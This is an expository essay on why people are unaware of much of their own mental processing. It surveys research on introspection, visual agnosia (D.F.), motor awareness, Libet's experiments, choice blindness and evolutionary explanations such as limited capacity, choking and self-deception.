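# Why we are unaware of much of what our minds do, and what evolution can tell us about it

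## What does it mean for a mental process to be conscious, and for it to be important?

We are unaware of much of what our brains do. People cannot describe the processing that lets them recognise a friend's face, finish a sentence or catch a ball, though they would be badly off without it. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about why. Some suggest that awareness of these processes would have added too little to survival for evolution to produce it. Others think consciousness has functions of its own, which explain where it occurs. Both answers depend on what "conscious" and "important" mean, and each word has several meanings.

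In *What makes a conscious process conscious?*, the psychologist Max Velmans (2014) asks readers to read this sentence silently: "If we don't increase the dustmen's wages, they will refuse to take the refuse." (Dustmen are British rubbish collectors.) In the reader's inner speech, the stress falls on the second syllable of the first "refuse", a verb, and on the first syllable of the second, a noun meaning rubbish. The two words are spelled the same, so the stress has to come from grammar and meaning. The reader's brain worked out which word was which and assigned the stress before the sound came to mind, without the reader noticing.

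### Three senses of "conscious process"

Velmans uses the example to distinguish three things people may mean when they call a process conscious. They may mean that a person can tell from experience that the process is happening, or how it works. They may mean that the person is aware of its results. Or they may mean that consciousness enters into the process and affects how it runs.

When people read, they are aware of results: the text in front of them, perhaps an inner voice, and a feeling of understanding or failing to understand. They are not aware of how they recognised the words or parsed the sentence. When people think in words, they do not observe how a thought gets into words, but the order in which their thoughts occur while solving a problem gives them some idea of how they went about it. Velmans allows that people are partly aware of such processes.

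Being aware of a mental process, or of its result, does not imply that consciousness helps carry out the process. Velmans points out that watching paint dry does not make it dry, and being aware of a mental process need not drive it either. If an experience is the result of a process, it comes too late to have contributed to that process.

These arguments are good but limited. The paint example shows that awareness of a process need not affect it, but not that awareness never does. Someone who notices a worry building up may change its course by noticing it. The timing argument rules out only that hearing the stress helped determine where it fell. That experience could still affect what comes next, for instance if the reader goes back over the sentence because it sounded wrong.

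Confusing the different senses of "conscious" can produce disagreements that are partly about words. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks reviewed research on decisions and found only weak evidence for unconscious influences. They counted a process as conscious if people had reportable knowledge of it. Velmans replied that unconscious processes influence behaviour everywhere, and that if people could report how their minds worked, nobody would need laborious experiments to find out. But it matters what the knowledge is about. A shopper may know that price decided a purchase without knowing anything about how the brain compares two prices.

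### Can a process be conscious at all?

Velmans leaves room for some awareness of processes, but the psychologist Peter White argues in *Three propositions about conscious experience and their implications for theories of consciousness* (2026) that no process can be conscious. White treats the brain as a system that combines, transforms, stores and moves information, such as the colour of a patch or the sound of a word. In his view, this information can be conscious, but the operations performed on it cannot.

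White asks readers to say any sentence aloud and then ask themselves how they did it. The order of sounds that separates "pets" from "pest" depends on timing within windows of some 20 to 50 milliseconds, and no speaker can say which movements of the tongue and lips produced the right order. Deliberate action may also depend on a process that nobody experiences, even though people feel themselves start to move. In experiments where people move a finger whenever they like and report when they felt the urge, the reported urge comes about 200 milliseconds before the movement. White identifies the urge with a copy of the motor command, which the brain compares with its plan. If the brain finds no error, it releases a block on the movement, and the movement begins. The feeling of deciding would then be one more piece of information from this process. That interpretation depends on a particular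 kind of model of motor control, and White grants that such models are not settled.

The psychologist George Miller wrote in 1962 that the result of thinking appears in consciousness, but the process does not. Ulric Neisser said the same of perception in 1967, and added that it seemed to be true of the higher mental processes too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, quoted both and pointed out that neither had cited any data on judgement, choice or problem solving. The evidence came from perception and memory, where the case is easiest to make. In Miller's example, people asked for their mother's maiden name answer at once, but can say little about how they came up with it.

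Nisbett and Wilson set out to supply the missing evidence on higher processes. They also suggested that people believe they can observe their own thinking because they mistake an intermediate result for the process. An acquaintance of theirs was sure of having observed the process of remembering their mother's maiden name. The acquaintance had first thought of an uncle's surname, which was the same name, but could not say how that surname had come to mind.

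If White is right, a creature with conscious processes could not occur, so natural selection could not have favoured one, and people's unawareness of their mental processes needs no special evolutionary explanation. But we may still need an evolutionary explanation for why brains supply so little conscious information about their own workings. A brain could keep information about its processing, such as which cues it used and how much each one counted, and by White's own distinction that information could be conscious. A person who had it would be aware of the process in the ordinary sense of being able to tell something about how it works.

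Researchers disagree about how much of their own mental processes people can notice. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, proposes that people miss many of these processes because their attention is elsewhere, just as viewers absorbed in a task miss a gorilla walking through the scene. For example, someone might estimate how common murder is by recalling cases and noting how easily they come to mind. Morris thinks that person could notice those steps by attending to them, though probably not the lower-level operations by which memory retrieves each case. For Morris, being aware of a process means being aware of its key component events, which requires less than knowing how the whole process works. Morris acknowledges that the evidence so far is circumstantial. Much of it comes from therapy and meditation, whose practitioners assume that people can learn to notice such events.

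There is better evidence for choices between options with several attributes. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes described by nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. Within each participant, reported and actual weights correlated at 0.80 on average in one study and 0.86 in another, and at 0.57 when the choice was between films. A sample of decision scientists had predicted about 0.44 for the homes. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 percent described this fully correctly, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing.

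An accurate report alone does not establish awareness, because a person might guess well. Nisbett and Wilson made this point with an experiment in which participants judged another person and reported what had influenced them. For judgements of intelligence, their reports correlated 0.94 with the real influences. Observers who had only a general description of the situation reached 0.98, so the participants' accuracy was not evidence of introspection. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Morris and colleagues made that comparison with observers who saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy. These observers still did clearly worse than the people who had made the choices.

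The results count heavily against the idea that people know nothing about how they choose, but there are reasons for caution. The participants knew from the start that they should attend to how they were choosing, which people seldom do when they rent a flat. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, although the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. White could also accept all of these numbers, since a weight is a piece of information.

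Some of the older evidence for that idea may also have been about the causes of a decision process rather than the process itself. In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known case, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings, tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, and never mentioned position when they explained their choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that researchers who cite the case confuse the two. A shopper might accurately observe her own comparing and deciding without knowing that the order on the table had influenced her choice.

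### Experience, access and metacognition

The word "conscious" is ambiguous even when applied only to results. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red, to feel pain, or to hear "refuse" in one's head. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. The reader of Velmans's sentence experienced inner speech and could also tell a friend that the rubbish might stay on the street. The two kinds of consciousness usually occur together. In *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) stress that the distinction is conceptual, that the two may be aspects of a single biological phenomenon, and that it remains open whether one ever extends further than the other.

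White dislikes the philosopher Ned Block's term "access consciousness". In White's view, it is merely access, and consciousness changes nothing in how the brain works. Even if White is wrong about that, when people in an experiment fail to report a picture, researchers learn something about access. They need a further inference to conclude whether the people experienced the picture.

Metacognition is monitoring and judging one's own mental states, as when someone feels confident in an answer or suspects a mistake. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* describes the usual way to measure it during a task, which is to have people rate their confidence as they go and check how closely the ratings track their performance. People can judge a mental state well without being aware of the process that produced it. Most people are rightly certain of their mother's maiden name,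 for example, but have no idea how they recalled it. Experience also doesn't seem to require metacognition. *Organizational transitions in awareness* (2026) gives the example of ordinary dreams, which can be vivid even though the dreamer does little reflecting or checking. An animal that cannot judge its own mental states might therefore still feel pain.

### Function and importance

Biologists use "function" in two senses, which Fitch and colleagues illustrate with feathers. A trait's causal-role function is what it does now in the system it belongs to. Its selected function is the past effect for which natural selection favoured it. An ostrich has wing feathers partly because its ancestors flew. It cannot fly, but the feathers may now help it regulate its temperature or perform displays. In birds that fly, the two functions match closely, which lets biologists infer from the shape of its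 feathers that the extinct *Archaeopteryx* was capable of powered flight. Some dinosaurs, however, had feathers before any animal flew with them.

The uses of awareness could also have changed over time. Patients in cognitive behavioural therapy learn to notice thoughts that normally slip past them, and if noticing them helps, awareness has a causal-role function. It cannot have been selected for that function, because the therapy is only some decades old. A present use for awareness is therefore not enough to explain why it evolved. Even if we found no present use, awareness might still have had one in the past.

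Functional importance is how much an organism's abilities or reproductive success would suffer if a process were missing. One way to measure it is to see which abilities are lost and which remain when the process is gone. For example, people with damage to the hippocampus and the regions around it become profoundly unable to remember new experiences but can still learn new actions. The method can mislead when the brain has a second way of doing the same job, because losing a working part then has little effect.

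The other measure is how much a process adds to reproductive success, meaning how many more surviving offspring organisms with the process have, on average, than otherwise similar organisms without it. As Fitch and colleagues point out, only outward effects count by this measure. An inner difference, however vivid, could not make an animal leave more young if it never changed what the animal did. The two measures can give different results. Losing the ability to read would end many people's careers, but for most of human existence there was nothing to read, so the loss would not have reduced anyone's number of surviving children.

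With these terms in hand, three questions that often pass for one come apart, because each calls for a different comparison.

1. Does the process matter? Compare an organism that has it with one that lacks it.
2. Does awareness of the process matter? Compare two organisms that both have the process, where only one can tell that it is going on or how it works.
3. Does awareness of its results matter? Compare two organisms that both have the process and both receive what it delivers, where only one experiences it.

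Analysing the grammar of the sentence about the dustmen is clearly important, since a reader who could not do it would not understand the threat. Readers manage without being aware of that analysis, but this does not show whether they would read better if they were aware of it. It is hardest to find out whether experiencing the result helps, because the usual ways of removing the experience, such as distracting the reader or flashing the words too briefly to see, probably remove some of the processing too.

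## How far apart are awareness and importance?

Brain damage sometimes takes away a person's awareness of something but leaves much of their ability to use it. The best-studied case is a woman known as D.F., whose brain was damaged by carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988, when she was 34. Afterwards she could still see colours and textures fairly well, but she could no longer recognise her husband by sight or tell a square block of wood from an oblong one.

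### Vision for action

An examiner once held up a pencil in front of D.F. and asked about its angle. According to the Royal Society of Biology's *Unconscious Vision*, she could tell that the pencil was yellow, but her guesses about the angle were no better than chance. When she reached out to take it, though, her hand turned on the way to match its angle.

Goodale, Milner and colleagues tested this more carefully in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them* (1991). D.F. could not turn a card to match the angle of a slot while keeping her arm still, but she could accurately post the card through the slot. Similarly, she could not show with her finger and thumb how wide a block was, yet when she reached for it, her grip opened in mid-air to suit its width.

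Milner and Goodale proposed that the brain has two visual systems. The ventral stream runs from the back of the brain down to the temporal lobe and supplies what people see and recognise. The dorsal stream runs up to the parietal lobe and guides movements from moment to moment. D.F. had lost a ventral area that analyses shape. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017) contrasts her with R.V., who had damage to both parietal lobes. R.V. could easily tell irregular objects apart but gripped them with finger and thumb in the wrong places, so they often slipped. The visual guidance of movement, which D.F. kept, is clearly important.

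D.F. is unusual because she lacks awareness of a result. Nobody who posts a letter knows how the hand finds the right angle, but most people, unlike D.F., can see the angle of the slot. Comparing her with them may suggest how much seeing it helps. For simple, immediate actions, it seems to help little. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) cites a comparison in which her card-posting was only slightly worse than that of 20 people her age. She does much worse at other tasks. If an object disappears and she has to wait two seconds before showing how she would pick it up, her grip no longer reflects its size, while healthy people can still do this after 30 seconds. When she tried to post a T-shaped block through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded about half the time. Nearly all her errors were of about 90 degrees, which suggests that she was using only one of the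 T's two lines.

D.F. lost the processing of shape along with the experience of it, so these failures do not show that the experience itself helps other people. When researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the same ventral area in healthy people, the pulses impaired delayed but not immediate grasping, a result that is ambiguous in the same way.

Some critics doubt that D.F. has a separate visual system for action. Schenk, in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* (2012), pointed out that she touches the object at the end of every grasp and could use the feel of it to adjust the next one, whereas her perceptual tests offered no such help. When Schenk used a mirror to make objects appear where they were not, her fingers closed on air and her grip stopped matching the objects' size. Whitwell and colleagues replied that grasping at nothing is a kind of mime, which relies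 on conscious perception. They repeated the test with a real block behind the mirror that always had the same width, whatever the mirror showed. D.F.'s grip matched the width she saw, even though touch gave her no useful information about it. This answers Schenk's objection fairly well, although two of the three researchers devised the theory they were defending.

The division of labour between the streams is less certain. Scans show that D.F. has dorsal damage too. In *A visual illusion that influences perception and action through the dorsal pathway*, de la Malla, Brenner and colleagues (2019) studied M.S., a man with extensive ventral damage who cannot identify objects but could judge which of two moving patches was faster. An illusion that made the patches seem faster or slower affected both his judgements and where he tapped when he tried to hit them. The dorsal stream may therefore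 process motion for both perception and action. If so, we cannot simply equate dorsal processing with unconscious processing. We would still need to explain how D.F. accurately grasps shapes she cannot report.

### Correcting a movement without noticing

Healthy people can also be wrong about what their hands are doing. In *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) had 13 people draw lines straight ahead of them on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed the line from a computer screen instead. On some trials the computer tilted the line by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to one side, and participants steered their hands the other way to make it look straight. When they were asked afterwards which way their hand had moved, they grossly underestimated how far it had strayed. Only four of the 13 got the direction right. They did no better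 when they answered by drawing the direction with their eyes closed.

The size of the deviation people miss varies a lot with the task. Fasola, Betka and colleagues (2026), in *Motor equivalence in motor awareness*, report that people in earlier studies accepted movements that deviated by up to 6.5 to 15 degrees as their own. In their own joystick task, participants corrected for the deviations, but on average the deviation had to reach about 27 degrees before they were as likely to reject it as to accept it. In another tracking task, described in *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, people could not tell a rotation of 20 degrees from none but noticed one of 60.

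The main criticism is that a yes-or-no report misses what people partly know. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021) asked 31 people to steer a cursor to a target, say whether the computer had made it deviate, and rate their confidence in that answer. Participants corrected every deviation and detected about two thirds of them. When they missed one, they were less confident the further the cursor had strayed, and they used the available information about as well in rating their confidence as when they detected a deviation. They also tended to answer "no" when in doubt. Some deviations counted as unnoticed may therefore have been faintly noticed. But a participant who suspects a deviation still does not know how their hand corrected it.

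A theory of motor control suggests which parts of a movement people are aware of. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, describe two kinds of model in the brain. An inverse model works from a goal, such as lifting a cup, to the commands that the muscles need. A forward model takes a copy of those commands and predicts what they will do. The brain uses its predictions in two ways:

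1. Before feedback arrives from the limb, it compares the predicted outcome with the goal and adjusts the commands if they are going to miss.
2. After the movement, it compares the predicted sensations with the real ones and tones down those it had predicted. This helps it distinguish the effects of its own movements from changes in the world.

Blakemore and colleagues suggest that people are aware of the goal and the predicted outcome, but not of the commands or the small corrections, and that they do not notice a mismatch between the predicted and actual outcome as long as they reach the goal. In one of their examples, participants moved a robot arm with the left hand, which made a second arm stroke the right palm with foam. The longer the stroke was delayed, up to 300 milliseconds, the more ticklish it felt, but nobody noticed the delay. Participants felt an effect of the comparison without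 knowing that it had taken place. Blakemore and colleagues call their account of what reaches awareness speculative, and the experiments support the existence of prediction better than they support any exact list of its conscious parts.

### The will to move

The forward model concerns how a movement runs, but people may also be unaware of how it starts. White's account of deliberate action relied on a 1983 finding by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and colleagues that people date their urge to move to about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Participants watched a dot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, flexed a wrist or fingers whenever they felt like it, and reported where the dot had been when they first wanted to move. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a slow change in voltage, the readiness potential, that began about 335 milliseconds before the reported urge. Libet concluded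 that the brain begins a voluntary act before the person is aware of wanting to act.

Libet's analysis included only five people. *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) combined 33 studies of the reported intention and found that it came 122 milliseconds before the movement on average. For the more important gap, between the brain activity and the intention, the meta-analysis found only six studies, which gave an average of 479 milliseconds with a wide margin of error. The order of events that Libet reported has therefore held up better than his numbers. Individual experiments have put the intention anywhere from 74 to 355 milliseconds before the movement (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023, *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*).

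It is also doubtful that the clock measures when people become aware of an intention. Participants report the dot's position from memory, seconds later, and the experience they are timing may have no sharp beginning. In another method, a probe, often a tone, interrupts people, and they hold still if they were already preparing to move. *Probing for intentions* explains that this method usually dates the intention to one or two seconds before the movement, which could be before the readiness potential starts. But if people need 300 milliseconds to work out whether they were preparing, the method dates the intention 300 milliseconds too early. The review *Conscious intention and human action* concludes that Libet's method was flawed and that the results no longer give a valid reason to doubt that conscious intentions cause actions.

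The readiness potential also precedes movements that people do not notice making. Triggiani and colleagues describe an experiment in which eight people counted down from 3,521 in threes while researchers watched for stray movements of the wrist or fingers. The potential appeared before the unnoticed movements, though it was smaller on average, so it cannot be a sign that someone is about to become aware of an intention. None of this evidence is about decisions with anything at stake, since the participants only chose when to make a pointless movement.

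### Reasons for choices

People usually have an explanation for their choices, but Nisbett and Wilson argued that such explanations are often wrong. In their stocking experiment, the four identical pairs attracted 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent of the choices from left to right. When the researchers asked directly about position, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and later named examples of various products. Learning the pair "ocean" and "moon", for example, made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Overall, learning related pairs roughly doubled the share of students who gave the target answer, from 10 to 20 percent. Students seldom mentioned the words when explaining their answers, and instead said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

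Some of those explanations may have been correct. If 10 percent would have given the target answer anyway, about half of the students who gave it after learning the words did not need the words, and "my mother uses it" could have been the right explanation for them. The stockings in the other experiment were identical, so a shopper who looked for a difference in quality could not have found a real one to report. Both experiments show that people can miss an influence on their choices, but not that their explanations are generally worthless.

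The psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, tested whether people would notice if they did not get what they chose. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once on about 13 percent of those trials, and on no more than about 26 percent when later suspicions were counted. Many explained the choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a detail, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

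Some people did notice the swap, and a few explanations fitted the original face better than the one they were handed. Those who missed it may just have had a poor memory of two strangers they had looked at for a few seconds. If so, they forgot which face they had chosen, which is different from never having known why they chose it. Still, they gave reasons for the wrong face with striking ease, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the speaker remembers what happened.

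The philosopher Peter Carruthers draws a stronger conclusion, that people learn their own thoughts as they learn other people's, by interpreting what they observe, except that they can also observe their own inner speech and mental images. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, his main evidence comes from experiments in which students write essays against their own opinions, for instance in favour of higher tuition fees. Only those who feel they chose freely to write the essay later report weaker opposition to the fees. Carruthers thinks their beliefs have not changed. In his view, they feel bad about what they did and give the answer that makes them feel better, without realising that it is untrue.

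A commentator on the essay objected that people can interpret their inner speech only if they already know that it tends to match their beliefs, and it is hard to see how they could have learned that without more direct access. People can also be wrong about themselves and still know themselves better than others do. In the study by Morris and colleagues, for example, people choosing homes knew their own priorities better than observers did. Carruthers could reply that only the choosers had their inner speech to go on. Even if that explains their advantage, much of what they reported about their choices was correct.

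### Learning by prediction

People are usually unaware of how they learn, too. After losing an arm, some patients can at first move the phantom limb they still feel, but later they cannot. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that the forward model keeps predicting movement, but no movement occurs, so the model gradually learns to stop predicting it. The patient notices only that the phantom has become stuck.

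According to a more ambitious hypothesis, predictive coding, the brain learns a great deal this way. It constantly predicts what it will sense next, and changes the connections between its neurons to predict better. A child might learn to add partly because adding predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But people doing arithmetic are aware of carrying the one, not of predicting what they will sense. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain's learning the theory explains. Even if it is right, arithmetic may be a poor example of an unnoticed process, because the brain may not need to keep making the predictions that built the skill in order to use it.

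*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares this with language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text. It argues that a person or program trained to predict need not be thinking about prediction when solving a problem. The comparison helps separate how an ability arose from how it works, but it is not evidence that brains learn by prediction.

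### Vivid awareness of things that matter little

A tune can go round in someone's head all afternoon, vividly enough to interrupt their work, without doing anything useful. A phantom arm can feel as present as a real one, though the arm is missing. The vividness of a particular experience is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters.

The processes behind these experiences can still be important. People who silently repeat a telephone number to keep it in mind may be using some of the same machinery that replays the tune. The tune may play when this useful ability is not otherwise in use. Similarly, the sense of where one's limbs are is essential to people who have not lost them.

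People are commonly unaware of how a mental process works. Unawareness of its results is rarer, and the evidence for it is much weaker. People in these cases could not say how their brains had turned a hand, corrected a line or retrieved the name of a detergent, and critics seldom claim that they could. The disputes are mostly about results, such as whether participants faintly noticed that a cursor had strayed, or saw the face they chose and then forgot it. D.F. is the clearest case of someone using a result without experiencing it, but she had also lost some of the processing. There are similar disputes about masked stimuli and about blindsight, in which people respond to things in a part of their visual field where they report seeing nothing.

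## Why might awareness of a process add little to survival?

People can seldom tell how their brains steer a hand or find a word. Philosophers and psychologists have offered at least five arguments that could explain why. All concern awareness of processes, and most assume that awareness of results was useful.

### Results are enough

An animal that sees a bear needs to get away from it. Its brain has built a representation of the bear from the light reaching its eyes, but knowing this would not help it escape. *The reality problem* (2012), a popular account of the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's theory of consciousness, turns the example into an argument about energy:

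1. A new mental capacity needs extra brain tissue, which burns sugar. The capacity will last only if it helps the animal find enough extra food to pay for it.
2. To know that the bear it sees is a representation, an animal would need a further representation, of the first one.
3. To survive, our ancestors only needed to know that there was a bear over there, or a wolf coming from the left.

The further representation would therefore have cost more than it brought in.

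Metzinger (2005), in *Précis*, calls a conscious representation transparent when attention cannot reach the earlier stages of processing that produced it. People look through it as if through a clean window, and seem to be in direct contact with the world. Metzinger thinks transparency saves time and neural resources, and keeps creatures from getting lost in exploring their own workings. Transparency comes in degrees. Sight is nearly always transparent, but when a line drawing of a cube flips from one interpretation to the other, people may briefly notice that they are seeing a construction. They usually recognise their thoughts as their own constructions, and emotions fall between sight and thought.

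In *Kinds of Minds*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett makes a similar argument using the rule from espionage that agents should know only what they need for their part of the job. Spies follow the rule for security. Dennett thinks living things follow it for economy, because the designs that are simplest and use the fewest resources evolve first. The piping plover, for example, nests on the ground and lures predators away by pretending to have a broken wing. It watches where the predator is looking and exaggerates its act if the predator loses interest. Some plovers try to drive cows away instead, since cows don't hunt birds. A person who did all this would have to reason about what the predator wants and believes. Dennett finds it hard to believe that the bird does. It only needs a nervous system that links the right behaviour to the right cues.

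If this argument is right, people should be unaware of a process when knowing about it would not change what they do, with exceptions where it would. Metzinger describes one such exception. A creature that can recognise an experience as a representation can also recognise that it may be false, and so tell appearance from reality, which he considers an enormous advantage.

Dennett also describes the opposite rule, which counts against the argument. Commandos in war films know the whole plan so that they can improvise when something goes wrong. Knowledge that can be used only within one skill doesn't help with improvising. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, but it cannot apply the information about eggs in its nervous system to any other problem. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, give everyday uses of self-knowledge.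 People who notice that they badly want to start an argument can leave the room, and people who know what they feel can decide whom to tell.

Dennett argues that such knowledge becomes useful only once creatures compare what they know, argue and ask each other for reasons. That may explain the plover's ignorance, but it doesn't explain ours, since people do all of these things. A better explanation is that most uses of self-knowledge require only knowing one's mental states, not the processes that produce them. To leave the room in time, someone has to notice that they are angry, but does not need to know how their brain produced the anger. This argument works well for the early stages of vision or the choice of muscle commands. It is weaker for the reasons behind a choice, because a shopper who knew that she tended to favour the item on the right could correct for it.

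The energy premise is also uncertain, because nobody has measured how much energy an extra layer of representation would use. Marcus Raichle and Mark Mintun (2006), in *Brain Work and Brain Imaging*, estimated that responding to the demands of the moment may add as little as 0.5 to 1 percent to the brain's energy use. Thinking about one's own thinking may therefore use little extra energy once the tissue exists. Growing and maintaining the tissue could take much more, but nobody knows how much.

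*The reality problem* also offers an explanation that would apply even if observing a mental process were useful and took no extra resources. If the brain assembles the image of a bear faster than attention can operate, people can observe only the finished image, not its assembly.

### Limited capacity

Awareness of a process might be useful but not worth having if it crowded out something more useful. Ben Zvi (2025), in *The evolution of human-type consciousness*, describes conscious processing as slow, error-prone and largely limited to one thing at a time. The brain's nonconscious control system, by contrast, handles many signals at once. Even a simple gesture requires many muscles to act with precise timing, and a person who had to supervise each of them would have no attention left for a threat such as a bear. Scientific American's *An Epitaph for Daniel Dennett, Philosopher of Consciousness*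 similarly says that we get our thoughts on a "need to know" basis so that data does not overwhelm us.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimated that people type, talk and solve puzzles at about 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about a billion. The lower figure measures behaviour, not awareness, but the difference between the two suggests how much information the brain has to leave out before a person acts.

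On this view awareness should go where it is needed, so people should attend to the steps of a skill while they are learning it, stop when it becomes routine, and start again when something goes wrong. Learning to drive is a familiar example. Ben Zvi goes further and cites research suggesting that people can eventually make complex decisions, do arithmetic and play chess without consciousness, sometimes faster and better than with it. One of the examples is very fast chess, but someone playing it still sees the board and knows which move they have chosen. They may be skipping most of the deliberate calculation, which is a much smaller loss of awareness than playing without consciousness.

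If the capacity for awareness is limited, it makes sense to use it sparingly, but this argument does not explain why the limit exists. Ben Zvi points out that slow, one-at-a-time conscious control appeared hundreds of millions of years after vertebrates had evolved fast control of many muscles at once, which looks like a step backwards.

Ben Zvi proposes that the two kinds of control have different jobs. Older parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum, produce precise and reliable movements. The neocortex, the folded outer layer that only mammals have, has noisy and unpredictable activity from which new ways of acting can emerge. An interface has to pick out one new idea at a time and pass it to the older system in a form simple enough to use, and Ben Zvi considers consciousness a by-product of that interface. Ben Zvi calls the hypothesis preliminary, and it has to explain why damage to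 the neocortex in humans so badly impairs ordinary movement and sight. Ben Zvi answers that the neocortex took over these jobs only recently, pointing out that cats and dogs move almost normally without their motor cortex.

A simpler reason for a bottleneck is that an animal has one body and cannot run left and right at once, so at some point its brain has to settle on a single course of action. Several theories of consciousness, including global workspace theory, link awareness to this kind of selection. But having to choose one action does not explain why people could not be aware of more than they act on.

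Limited capacity may explain why nobody has a detailed running view of their own processing, but it does not explain why people get no summary at all of so many processes. People can be aware of something without concentrating on it, and *The reality problem* notes that most of what they are aware of is at the fringe of consciousness. A faint signal that a process was under way or going badly would take up little room. People do have signals like this, such as the feeling that a name is on the tip of the tongue. In the study by Pereira and colleagues, participants who missed a cursor's deviation were also less confident when the deviation was larger.

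### Attention that gets in the way

Golfers who think too hard about a short putt tend to miss it. Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr (2001) investigated why in *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance*. In their account, practice joins the steps of a movement into a single procedure that runs without attention. Attending to the steps breaks the procedure up again, so the person has to run it piece by piece, which is slower and creates more opportunities for mistakes.

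They first asked experienced golfers and novices to describe how to putt in general, and then to recall a putt they had just made. The experienced golfers gave fuller general descriptions than the novices but remembered less about the particular putt. They remembered more when they used an oddly shaped and weighted putter, which upset their routine. This suggests that experienced golfers normally pay little attention to the steps of a putt while making it.

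Beilock and Carr then trained beginners to putt in three ways. One group just practised. Another practised while listening for a particular word. The third practised in front of a video camera and expected golf coaches to study the film. Afterwards, all three groups putted under pressure, with money for themselves and a partner depending on whether they improved. The first two groups got worse, while the group that had trained on camera improved.

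Two common explanations of choking are that pressure distracts people and that it makes them watch what they are doing. The results support the second, because practising under observation helped people cope with pressure and practising with a distraction didn't. In a further experiment, pressure improved putting early in training and harmed it later. This also fits the second explanation, because a beginner has no smooth procedure for that watching to break up.

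Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002) tested attention more directly in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*. Experienced golfers putted less accurately when they had to monitor their swing and say "stop" as it ended than when they had to listen for a tone. Skilled footballers using their better foot dribbled worse when they had to keep track of which side of it had touched the ball than when they were distracted. But they did better with their weaker foot when they monitored it, as did novices with either foot. This is what we would expect if the harm argument is right, since awareness of the steps should hurt people only once the steps have become automatic.

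Later research has made the broader claim less certain. Dozens of studies have compared people who attend to their own body, such as their arms during a golf swing, with people who attend to the effect of the movement, such as the motion of the club. One large meta-analysis found that attending to the effect improved performance by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, Brad McKay and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data, correcting for the tendency to publish only positive results, and the average advantage fell to about 0.01 of a standard deviation. The effects varied considerably between studies, for reasons the researchers could not identify. The reanalysis undermines the general advice to keep one's mind off one's body, but it does not refute Beilock and Carr's findings about practised skills, because both groups were attending to something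 about the movement.

It is also hard to tell whether awareness itself harmed performance in the golf and football experiments. Having to say "stop" gives a golfer an extra task, and noticing her wrists may lead her to try to control them. The philosopher Barbara Montero, a former ballet dancer, argues in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts often think about their movements to good effect, and that the monitoring tasks in such experiments have little in common with what experts attend to. A good footballer, for example, would not choose to keep track of the side of her foot during a match.

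The evidence is also limited because the golfers were aware only of the results of motor control, though in finer detail than usual. They felt their arms move and saw the club swing. None of them became aware of how the brain selects commands for the muscles, and no experiment has shown that such awareness would spoil a putt. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that people can harm a well-practised skill by attending closely to its parts. A hunter throwing a spear would have had the same problem, so letting attention move on to the target may have given some advantage.

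### Useful ignorance

People cannot give away a secret they do not know. In *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception*, William von Hippel and Robert Trivers (2011) apply this idea to the mind. People can gain from misleading others, but a deliberate liar has to remember the truth, keep the story straight and hide any nerves. Someone who sincerely believes the falsehood has none of these problems. Others may also forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie. Natural selection could therefore have favoured minds that keep some unwelcome truths out of awareness.

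Von Hippel and Trivers use "self-deception" broadly, to include cases where a person stops looking for information once the news is good, remembers their own conduct as kinder than it was, or finds a noble reason for a selfish act. If they are right, the resulting ignorance should concern motives and failings that other people would like to know about, increase when there is someone to persuade, and make people more persuasive. The argument does not apply to how the brain detects edges or conjugates verbs, since nobody gains by hiding those.

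Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019) tested two of these predictions in *Deception and Self-Deception*, with 688 participants in two experiments. After a difficult mental task, half the participants learned that they could earn money by convincing someone, face to face, that they had done better than others. They then privately rated their own performance more overconfidently than the other half did. The researchers also gave participants partly random feedback, and those whose confidence rose because of lucky feedback were more persuasive in the later conversations.

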